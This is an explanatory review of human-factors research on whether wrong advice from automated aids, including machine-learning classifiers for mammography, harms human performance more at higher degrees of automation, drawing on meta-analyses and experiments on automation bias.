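# Does wrong machine-learning advice cause a larger fall in performance at higher automation?

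## The claim about higher automation and the evidence for it

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. For example, it might sort mammograms, the X-ray images in which radiologists look for breast cancer, into suspicious and clear. When a radiologist sees the output as a suggested answer, it is a recommendation, which the radiologist can adopt or overrule. The harm from a wrong recommendation depends on the radiologist as well as the program, because a doctor who notices the mistake loses only a minute or two, while one who misses it may send a woman home with an untreated cancer.

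Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, claim that the more of a task an automated aid does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of work such as flying, air traffic control and process control, and in much of it the aid fails by stopping altogether. A classifier, by contrast, keeps running but gives wrong recommendations on some cases, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them from the rest. Anyone testing the claim on classifiers must therefore first establish what the researchers meant by doing more of a task and by failing.

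### Stages, levels and degree of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that an aid can take over into four stages. For a mammography aid they would look like this:

- Gathering information: the program marks an area of the image for the radiologist to look at.
- Analysing information: the program combines what is in the image with the patient's earlier scans and estimates the chance of cancer.
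- Choosing an action: the program recommends a biopsy, or recommends against one.
- Carrying out the action: the program books the biopsy.

Within each stage, an aid's level of automation is how much of the work it does. Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of these levels in 1978. When the task is choosing an action, the mammography program at a low level offers the radiologist a list of options, such as a biopsy, another scan in six months, or nothing. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless the radiologist vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone.

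Degree of automation combines stages and levels. The main evidence for the claim is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They ranked one aid as more automated than another, other things being equal, if it had a higher level within a stage, supported a later stage, or combined higher levels with more stages. A program that estimates the chance of cancer and also recommends a biopsy has a higher degree of automation than one that only gives the estimate, but these rules don't measure how much higher.

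Some pairs of aids can't be ranked by degree of automation. For example, one program might deliver only a finished diagnosis, while another offers a rough diagnosis and lists possible actions. The first works at a higher level and the second reaches a later stage, and the rules don't specify which matters more. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis compared such a pair. Classifiers are also hard to place, because a program can turn the same score into an analysis ("probably cancer") or an action ("biopsy").

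### What the claim predicts

One program might show radiologists its estimate of the chance of cancer, while a more automated one also recommends for or against a biopsy. The claim predicts that when both programs are right, radiologists who get the recommendation will have better routine performance, which is the performance of person and aid together while the aid works. It also predicts that these radiologists will do worse when both programs fail. There is a trade-off only if both predictions hold, so an experiment that measures only one of them tests half of the claim.

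The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of the current state of what they are working on and what the automation is doing with it. A radiologist who decides on the biopsy herself has to look closely at the image. If the program decides, she can look less closely, which reduces her workload when the program works but leaves her knowing less about the image when it fails. Onnasch and her coauthors connect this with a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given.

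Even if the trade-off is real, which aid a hospital should use also depends on how often the aid is wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman argued in 2000 that a designer should multiply the loss from a failure by its probability before comparing it with the routine benefit. If a program is wrong on 5 cases in 100, the extra loss on each wrong case has to be 19 times the extra gain on each right case for the two to cancel out.

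### The 2014 meta-analysis

Onnasch and her coauthors searched the literature from 1990 onwards and found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team could not pool the results in the ordinary way and used ranks instead. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0, and then by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance unless the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them.

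The authors then computed Kendall's tau for each experiment and averaged the taus across experiments. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from +1, where every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings, to −1, where every pair comes in the opposite order.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | Direction in the single experiments |
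|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 negative, 3 zero or nearly so, 1 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

The averages for routine performance, return-to-manual performance and situation awareness differ significantly from zero at the 5% level on one-tailed tests, and the average for workload falls just short. All four are in the direction the claim predicts. The benefit appears more consistently than the costs.

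An average of −.34 measures how consistently performance got worse as automation rose, but not how much worse it got. All significant drops count the same, whatever their size, and a real drop counts as no drop if the experiment was too small to detect it.

Some of the +.51 may reflect the presence of automation rather than its degree, because the ranking includes manual work as its lowest level. If an experiment compared manual work with a weak aid and a strong aid, and both aids improved performance by the same amount, tau would be about +.8 even though the strong aid was no better than the weak one.

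The bigger problem for classifiers, though, is how failure is defined. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task by hand after the aid has broken down completely. In the mammography example, the program crashes and the radiologist reads the rest of the day's images alone. She may be out of practice, but she knows the program has stopped. If the program keeps running and wrongly reports an image as clear, nothing alerts her to the error, and her result depends on whether she checks.

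A commission error is a mistake made by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing something because the aid raised no alert. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available evidence, can cause both. Onnasch and her coauthors counted such errors as measures of situation awareness, reasoning that a person who follows wrong advice has not realised that the automation made a mistake. They also included questionnaires and direct tests of what people know about the current situation in this category. If an experiment had several of these measures, they merged them into a single ranking.

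So the −.34, the figure that most resembles a general result about failure, does not cover wrong recommendations. The evidence on those is part of the −.29, but it is mixed with quite different measures and can't be separated using the published table.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

To find when the trade-off grows, the paper also examines the six experiments in which the higher degree of automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, the same step as from the estimate of cancer to the biopsy recommendation. In these six, the average tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The paper concludes that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the aid takes over some or all of the choice, and advises designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

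The −.90 would be a striking result if six experiments stood behind it. Only two do. The nine correlations that average to the published −.34 include just two from this group of six: −1 from an experiment that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published in 2011, and −.82 from one that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published in 2012. Their mean is −.91, which matches the reported figure but for rounding. The other four experiments have no return-to-manual result. Both of the remaining two come from the same small group of researchers, and Onnasch and Manzey are authors of the meta-analysis as well. (The six routine correlations, for their part, average about +.74 in the table and not +.68, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.)

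The paper gives no separate figure for situation awareness in these six experiments, but one can be calculated from its table. Three of the six measured it, with correlations of 0, 0 and −.71. Their average is about −.24, slightly weaker than the −.29 for all eleven experiments. This measure, which includes commission errors, therefore shows no sign that crossing the boundary made things worse, though three experiments are too few to rule that out.

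### The dispute over professional operators

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Norwegian Institute for Energy Technology centred their 2018 criticism on this in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They looked separately at the other four experiments, whose participants were military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. For routine performance, the correlations in these four are +1, 0, 0 and −.82. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and the correlation is zero in each. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and that correlation is also zero.

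This is a fair objection about how widely the 2014 result applies. It is weaker as evidence that the effect disappears among professionals, because a zero in this table means only that an experiment found no significant difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, described an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked by hand and with three degrees of automation. The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the plant's written procedures, and it involved no machine learning. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Workload did not change as predicted, and neither did performance when the automation failed.

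The experiment matches one that the two researchers had presented two years earlier, and dated to 2002, in a talk called *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). According to the slides, the rise in situation awareness only just reached significance (p = .05). But the operators reported more difficulty keeping track of what the automation was doing (being "out of the loop"), and this effect was clearer than the rise in situation awareness. The slides also cover another experiment from 2002, in a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance at failure. This is a weak test because the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

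Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same 2020 issue of the journal *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed in the simulator, while the procedure system kept working. This is like testing a mammography program by giving radiologists an unusually difficult cancer while the program keeps giving them the right answer, and a more capable aid might well help with that. A proper test would have removed the procedure system without warning or had it suggest wrong steps.

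In their reply, Wickens and his colleagues also criticized the measures. The crews had judged how important various plant readings were, but the critics argued that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off in either direction. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference in performance at failure. The critics also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' ratings.

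Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work. Other evidence from nuclear control rooms does not support their result on situation awareness. In 2021 Qing Tao reported experiments with emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. Operators using the most automated procedures performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

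The objection about the valve seems right, so the experiment is not evidence about aids that fail. In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues said the claim covers any situation in which the automation "fails or commits errors", and they gave wrong steps from the procedure system as an example. But the strongest evidence they had published for the claim, the return-to-manual result from 2014, covers only complete breakdowns and not wrong recommendations.

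### A larger experiment from 2025

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the prediction about failure with far more people than most studies in this literature. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task that involved spotting pairs of aircraft that would come too close and changing the altitude of one. All the students first practised by hand. Half then worked with a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths but left the students to judge whether the two would conflict. The other half worked with a higher degree, which moved one of the aircraft itself. The comparison therefore crosses the boundary from the 2014 paper and extends to automation that carries out the action.

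The automation was simulated, not a trained model. It handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six in both groups. When it missed a conflict, it did not highlight it in one group and did not change an altitude in the other, but the display still showed the automation as active. The students had to notice the miss and deal with the conflict.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a moderate difference of nearly half a standard deviation (d = .46). There is no clear evidence that they failed to resolve more of these conflicts, because the proportion resolved did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .14). A 12-second delay can matter a great deal in air traffic control, but a study of medical advice that scored only whether final answers were correct would not have detected it.

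The experiment did not test the prediction about routine performance, because the researchers did not measure how well students detected conflicts while the automation worked. They also did not measure situation awareness. Students with the higher degree of automation trusted it much more (d = .95). This fits the idea that people check a more capable aid less, but greater trust alone doesn't show that the students checked less.

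Griffiths and colleagues call their measure return-to-manual performance, but their students faced something between a breakdown and a wrong recommendation. The automation kept running and failed on single cases without warning, as a classifier does, but it failed by doing nothing. The medical equivalent would be a mammography program that overlooks a tumour and marks nothing, and a radiologist who then misses the tumour makes an omission error. The higher degree of automation never moved the wrong aircraft, so its users had no wrong action to accept or reject.

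The highlights shown to the other group, which had the lower degree of automation, came closer to misleading advice. They marked real conflicts but also near misses, which were pairs of aircraft that would pass close to each other but stay far enough apart. The students knew from their instructions that a highlight did not guarantee a conflict, but they still tried more often than students with the higher degree of automation to separate aircraft that were not in conflict (d = .63).

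## Experiments in which an automated aid gave wrong advice

An automated aid can fail by stopping, by recommending something wrong, or by missing something and showing nothing. Experiments on the lumberjack effect have used all three kinds of failure, and a result about one may not hold for the others. The aids in this section were simulated rather than trained classifiers, and the experimenters decided when they would fail.

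### What a person has to do in each failure

A radiologist whose mammography program stops has to rely on her own skill and, if it stops mid-case, on what she already knows about that case.

If the program recommends a biopsy for a harmless cyst, the radiologist can make the wrong decision even if her skill has not declined. To avoid the error, she has to find a reason to doubt a recommendation that looks just like the correct ones, and then trust her own reading over it. But she can at least examine the particular spot the recommendation concerns.

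If the program misses a tumour, it marks no spot for the person reading the image to examine. Because she doesn't know which image contains the missed tumour, she can find it only by searching every image in full without relying on the program, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

A classifier usually fails by giving wrong advice or by missing something, because it assigns every image to one of its categories, even if it wasn't trained on anything similar. The same error can be either kind of failure, depending on what the program displays. If the classifier wrongly classes an image with a tumour as clear, the radiologist sees a wrong recommendation when the program shows "no cancer", but just an unmarked image when it only marks suspicious areas.

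A little evidence suggests that misses do more harm than false alarms. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, studied air traffic controllers who had automated help detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the automation was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, but this difference was marginal.

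### Pilots with a status display or a command display

The usual evidence that wrong advice does more harm at a higher degree of automation comes from three experiments that predate machine-learning aids. In the oldest, published by Crocoll and Coury in 1990, people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some had an aid that reported an aircraft's status, some had one that recommended an action, and some had both. Wrong information did less harm when people had only the status report.

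The most realistic of the three experiments tested 27 professional pilots on landing approaches in icy conditions (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*). Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but the right responses are nearly opposite, so a pilot who is wrong about where the ice is can make things worse by reacting.

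Sarter co-wrote *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which describes the wider project and the design of the experiment. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display telling them how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time. The project was also developing a neural network to estimate the effects of ice on an aircraft, but in the pilot experiment the researchers controlled the accuracy of the display themselves, so its mistakes were seeded errors.

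Both displays helped when they were right and left pilots worse off than no aid when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues gave the stall rates:

| Condition | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid with accurate information | 18% |
| Aid with inaccurate information | 89% |

If these rates held across all approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would have led to stalls on about 39% of approaches, compared with 30% without an aid. The aid would have had to be right on about five approaches in six just to match the 30% rate.

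But the rates combine the two displays, so they measure the harm from wrong information, not the extra harm from a higher degree of automation. Sarter and Schroeder did report that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues added that a command display may still be preferable when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even though it will sometimes prompt the wrong action.

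The pilots had evidence against the wrong advice because the simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, which differs between the airframe and the controls. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) attribute most of the harm to pilots who followed the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it.

Accounts differ on whether the command display gave the location of the ice. According to Manzey and colleagues, it gave both the location and the recommended response. According to Bragg and colleagues, the status group received the location and the command group received the response. If Bragg and colleagues are right, the command display took over a later stage of the work but also withheld the diagnosis behind its recommendation. A pilot who felt the controls shake could compare that directly with "tailplane ice" on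 a status display, but with a command display he first had to work out which kind of ice the command assumed. The extra harm might then come from the missing diagnosis, and a display that gave both the location and the response might have avoided it.

### Targeting decisions under time pressure

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 participants a military command-and-control task in which they chose an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it with. Of the four aids tested, one only supplied information, and the other three took over progressively more of the decision, up to recommending a single best choice. The aids were right in either 80% or 60% of cases.

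All four aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, people chose less accurately than they did by hand, and Manzey and colleagues note that the drop was most pronounced with the aid that recommended one specific choice. The difference between information and decision aids appeared at 80% reliability but not at 60%, where wrong output from either kind of aid reduced accuracy. This fits the idea that people check an aid less when it has usually been right.

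Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, described a task of this kind in more detail. A map showed three enemy units, several friendly units and a headquarters. Participants had 10 seconds to pair an enemy unit with a friendly one, following rules about distance, and the aid recommended a pairing. They could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. The 100 participants did 50 trials by hand, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was wrong on 40 of them.

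The researchers chose participants to form two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Without the aid, the groups made the correct choice on about 84% and 83% of trials. With the aid, which was right 80% of the time, they did so on about 90% and 88%. The aid therefore helped overall, unlike the one in the icing simulator, even though both groups were less accurate when its advice was wrong than when it was correct. The group that was more accurate on the wrong-advice trials had also clicked the information button more often. A genetic association in 100 people needs replication, but the link between checking and catching errors is plausible regardless of the genetics. The experiment used only one aid, so it cannot show whether a higher degree of automation makes errors harder to catch.

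### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen correct ones

In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues measured how well the same people performed when the aid gave wrong advice and when they had to go back to working manually. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an alarm went on and the student had to identify the fault and send a repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to keep the affected part of the system stable.

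The researchers assigned 14 students to each of four groups. One group worked by hand throughout. The others used one of three aids:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left everything else to the student.
- The recommendation aid named the fault and listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out.
- The execution aid named the fault, listed the actions and, once the student confirmed, carried them out itself.

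The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six regular faults. All the students worked manually in the first block so the researchers could measure their starting skill. The three aided groups used their aids in the next three blocks and returned to manual work in the last. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in the middle blocks. An extra fault occurred at the end of the fourth block, and every aid diagnosed it wrongly. The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

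| Measure | Diagnosis aid | Recommendation aid | Execution aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault, aid correct | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range, aid correct | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Oxygen control by hand, last block against first | better | better | slightly worse |

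The aids improved routine performance. Students with any of the aids identified close to 100% of the faults correctly at the first attempt, compared with about 91% in the manual group over the same blocks. The execution aid brought the largest gains. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the execution aid identified faults faster because they accepted the diagnoses sooner.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by at least 36 percentage points in every aided group. Nearly all the aided students' answers were right when the aid was right, but 18 of the 42 students followed its wrong diagnosis of the extra fault. That fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students in the manual group identified it correctly.

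The harm did not grow with the degree of automation. The share of students who followed the wrong advice was lowest with the execution aid, the most automated of the three, but the differences between the groups were far from statistically significant and rest on very few people. The results for the execution and diagnosis aids differed by only one student, and a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 43 percentage points in favour of the execution aid to 29 points against it. The experiment therefore can't exclude a substantial effect of the degree of automation.

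Return-to-manual performance got worse at the highest degree of automation on one measure, oxygen control. In the last block, students who had used the diagnosis aid or the recommendation aid kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, presumably because of practice. Students who had used the execution aid did slightly worse than at the start. The difference was significant (p < .05) when the researchers pooled the two less automated groups, but they called the evidence weak. The proportion of correct manual diagnoses showed no such decline in any group.

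Lost practice can explain why the two kinds of failure gave different results. Users of the execution aid had gone through three blocks without stabilising the oxygen themselves, so they were out of practice at a skill they needed once the aid was gone. They had kept checking diagnoses and could still diagnose, and accepting or rejecting the wrong diagnosis did not depend on the skill they had lost.

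The design of the life-support experiment also made a difference between the aids less likely, because all three displayed the wrong diagnosis and differed only in how much help they gave after it. In the icing experiment, one group received a false location and the other a false instruction. The two experiments therefore test different versions of the claim. The life-support experiment is closer to the case of a hospital that adds automatic booking of biopsies to a program but leaves its diagnosis unchanged, while the icing experiment is closer to that of a hospital that replaces a displayed probability of cancer with an instruction.

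Time pressure may matter too. Participants in the targeting task had 10 seconds, and a pilot close to a stall has little time to reason about where the ice is. The students were timed but had no fixed deadline for their diagnosis. None of these experiments varied both time pressure and degree of automation, so this is a guess.

### How people checked the advice

The life-support simulator hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for 10 seconds. Manzey and colleagues could therefore work out which readings a student needed to confirm or reject a diagnosis, and count how many of them the student opened before sending the repair order.

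While the aids were right, students opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this hardly changed over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort. The degree of automation affected checking only for the most complex faults, where a full check also required students to intervene in the system and watch the effect. On these faults, students with the execution aid tended to look at the readings but skip the interventions. The usual explanation of the lumberjack effect predicts this drop in checking at the higher degree of automation, but these students did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often.

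Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis and sent the wrong repair order, seven had skipped the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect if they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who followed it spent the same time as before. Manzey and colleagues suspected these students of "looking-but-not-seeing", or checking the readings without taking in what was on the screen. But the timing data could not fully rule out that a student had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid.

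They ran a second experiment to find out, with 88 engineering students and only the execution aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite having registered all the contradictory evidence, and he could not give a clear reason.

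The numbers are small, but the answers support the inattention explanation. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. In a similar test with a classifier, a log of which images a radiologist opened is therefore poor evidence that she checked the advice. A log of how long she spent on each image would be better, and her answers to questions asked straight after the decision would be better still.

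The second experiment also varied students' experience with the aid before the critical error. Half of them received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, the aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical error.

| Earlier experience | Followed the error after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed the error after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
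| One earlier error | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

About 20% of students who had not encountered an earlier error by the aid followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. A longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had encountered the earlier error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

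This limits how much we can learn about classifiers from the first experiment. People are least suspicious when an aid makes its first mistake after 18 correct answers. A radiologist whose program is wrong on one case in twenty will see errors every day, so she might check more carefully than the students did. But the students found out about their mistakes within minutes, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order. A radiologist may learn that she missed a cancer only months later, or never, and errors she doesn't notice can't make her more careful.

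The share of participants who followed wrong advice also varied widely between experiments that used much the same task. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in two 2008 studies by Bahner and her coauthors. With the execution aid, the rate for a first error was 35.7% in the first of the 2012 experiments and 20.5% in the second. These gaps are at least as large as any difference between the three aids. Comparing a highly automated aid from one study with a less automated aid from another would therefore show very little about the effect of automation.

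Lorenz and his coauthors found in 2002, with an earlier version of the simulator, that higher automation can lead to more checking. Their most automated aid carried out its repair plan unless the operator vetoed it. Its users spent more time checking diagnoses than users of an aid that only recommended actions, and they did better after the aid broke down completely. But the most automated aid allowed a fixed waiting period for the veto, which gave its users time to check. Manzey and colleagues also point to strong practice effects in the study, so it is hard to attribute the result to the degree of automation.

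### Experiments that separated stopping from being wrong

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the effects of losing an aid's advice and receiving wrong advice. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control task, using an aid that was right often enough that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, one group received no advice and another received wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate than with correct advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Since both groups had used the same aid, this difference must come from the wrong advice rather than from lost skill. The experiment did not vary the degree of automation, but it shows that return-to-manual performance can seriously understate the harm from an aid that keeps running and is wrong.

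In a 2020 experiment, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues varied both the degree of automation and how it failed. Students tracked the vessels around a simulated submarine. The lower-degree aid gathered and analysed information, and the higher-degree aid recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid either disappeared or gave incorrect advice. Students coped with the removal of either aid, and those with the higher-degree aid also coped when its advice was wrong. The higher degree improved routine performance and lowered workload, and the researchers found no additional drawbacks compared with the lower degree.

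A second submarine experiment by the same group, published in 2021, tested higher levels of automation. One aid recommended how to classify each vessel, and another carried out the classification itself. Late in the task, each aid got a classification wrong. Students whose aid acted for them were less likely to notice the error than those whose aid only recommended. Immediately afterwards, they also classified vessels less accurately than students who had worked without automation throughout. A person whose aid only recommends has to act before an error takes effect, which gives them an occasion to notice it, whereas a person whose aid acts alone has to interrupt it. The result therefore supports the claim for the step from recommending an action to carrying it out, but most medical classifiers leave the action to the doctor.

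The table lists the experiments that compared degrees of automation, grouped by kind of failure. It includes the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, in which the automation missed conflicts.

| Experiment | Failure | Effect of the higher degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012 | Aid removed | Slightly worse manual control, no effect on diagnosis |
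| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2020 | Aid removed | No additional cost |
| Crocoll and Coury, 1990 | Wrong advice | Larger cost |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Wrong advice | Larger cost |
| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007 | Wrong advice | Larger cost at 80% reliability |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012 | Wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2020 | Wrong advice | No additional cost |
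| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2021 | Wrong advice or wrong action | Fewer people noticed the error |
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2025 | Missed conflict | Slower response |

### How firm the claim was for wrong advice

The 2014 meta-analysis included the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, by Sarter and Schroeder, and by Rovira's team, but its table has no entry for any of them under situation awareness, the category for errors in following wrong advice. The three experiments that most directly support the claim therefore contributed nothing to its estimate for that category.

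The life-support experiment has an entry there, a correlation of −.71. This is exactly the value that results if the manual group does best and the three aids tie, as happened with commission errors. So the figure probably reflects the harm from having any aid at all, rather than from having a more automated one.

Before anyone tested classifiers, experiments had clearly shown that wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would be with no aid. This was true of students and of commercial pilots in a moving simulator. The claim that the loss is greater at a higher degree of automation was plausible but unsettled. The best evidence for it came from small experiments that compared aids that recommended an action with aids that only reported a status, particularly when people had only seconds to decide. There was no good evidence that wrong advice does more harm when the diagnosis stays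 the same and the aid does more of the work that follows, as long as a person still has to approve that work.

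## Ranking machine-learning aids by how much of the decision they do

An experiment on classifiers needs at least two aids and a good reason for calling one of them more automated. A starting point is the rules of the 2014 meta-analysis, under which an aid is more automated if, other things being equal, it has a higher level within a stage, reaches a later stage, or does both. These rules can't rank an aid that reaches a later stage against one that covers an earlier stage more fully. That would require knowing how much extra analysis is equivalent to one step towards a choice, and Onnasch and her coauthors had no confidence that anyone could measure this. Jamieson and Skraaning ranked the conditions in one of their own experiments by the same method, but doubted that such rankings can support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness.

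The rule about later stages works poorly for classifiers. In the older experiments, an aid that helped with a later stage usually helped with the earlier ones too, but a classifier can recommend a biopsy without showing where the suspicious area is or how likely cancer is. The rule ranks this program above one that shows both, even though a radiologist who wants to question the recommendation has to find and judge the area herself.

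A stricter test compares the two aids stage by stage, counting only the help that reaches the radiologist. One aid is more automated only if it gives her at least as much help at every stage and more help in at least one. This test ranks fewer pairs of aids, but its rankings are harder to dispute.

### A mammography program in six versions

Radiologists report mammograms in standard categories called BI-RADS. The higher categories include advice to do a biopsy, so a program that suggests one of them is also recommending an action.

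| Version | What the radiologist gets | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted worklist | Suspicious exams at the top of the list | Gathering information |
| Mark | A circle around a suspicious area | Gathering information |
| Probability | An estimated chance of cancer | Analysing information |
| Category | A recommended BI-RADS category | Choosing an action |
| Pre-filled report | A draft containing that category, to edit and sign | Part of carrying it out |
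| Result unless vetoed | A report that goes out after a set time unless she stops it | Carrying it out |

Every pair of versions can be ranked if each version keeps everything above it in the table and adds one function. But real products often offer one function without the others, which makes many pairs harder to rank. For example, the triage software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears flags an exam for early reading but does not mark the finding.

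| Pair | Rules of 2014 | Stage-by-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| Mark alone / mark and probability | Mark and probability higher | Mark and probability higher |
| Mark alone / probability alone | Probability higher | No ranking |
| Probability alone / category alone | Category higher | No ranking |
| Category / report pre-filled with it | Pre-filled report higher | Pre-filled report higher |
| Pre-filled report / same report issued unless vetoed | Issued report higher | Issued report higher |
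| Sorted worklist / mark | No ranking | No ranking |
| Category for every exam / automatic results for clearly normal exams only | No ranking | No ranking |

A sorted worklist directs the radiologist's attention between patients, while a mark directs it within an image. No common scale of levels covers both. The worklist also reveals some of the program's analysis, because a radiologist who knows how the program sorts the list can guess that the exam at the top has a high score. An experimenter who wants to study marks alone should therefore shuffle the exams.

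In the last pair, the automatic program does the whole job for women whose exams are clearly normal and nothing for the others. It is more automated than the other program for the first group and less automated for the second, so a researcher can rank the two programs within each group but not overall.

Ranking the pre-filled report requires a more exact description of it. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* distinguishes software that drafts text for a person to sign from software that writes data into the patient's record or proposes orders ready to carry out. A draft that also sets up the biopsy order does more of the work than one that contains only text. Either kind makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, since the radiologist can accept the draft by signing it but has to edit it to reject it.

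### The stages of devices already on the market

In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell and colleagues (2021) found 49 machine-learning devices with FDA approval by February 2020 and sorted them by the latest of these stages that each one automated. They worked from the approval documents and did not test how clinicians used the devices.

| Latest stage automated | Devices | Example |
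|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 4 | Making MRI scans sharper |
| Analysing information | 14 | Measuring the volume of brain structures |
| Choosing an action | 29 | Marking signs of breast cancer |
| Carrying it out | 2 | Capturing an ultrasound image once its quality is good enough |

Lyell and colleagues classed marking a suspicious area as choosing. They reasoned that a mark shows the device has reached a decision about whether cancer is present, and they counted any output that settles the clinical task as a decision. Onnasch and her coauthors placed the start of choosing at a later step. In their medical example, a diagnosis is still analysis, and choosing begins with the treatment.

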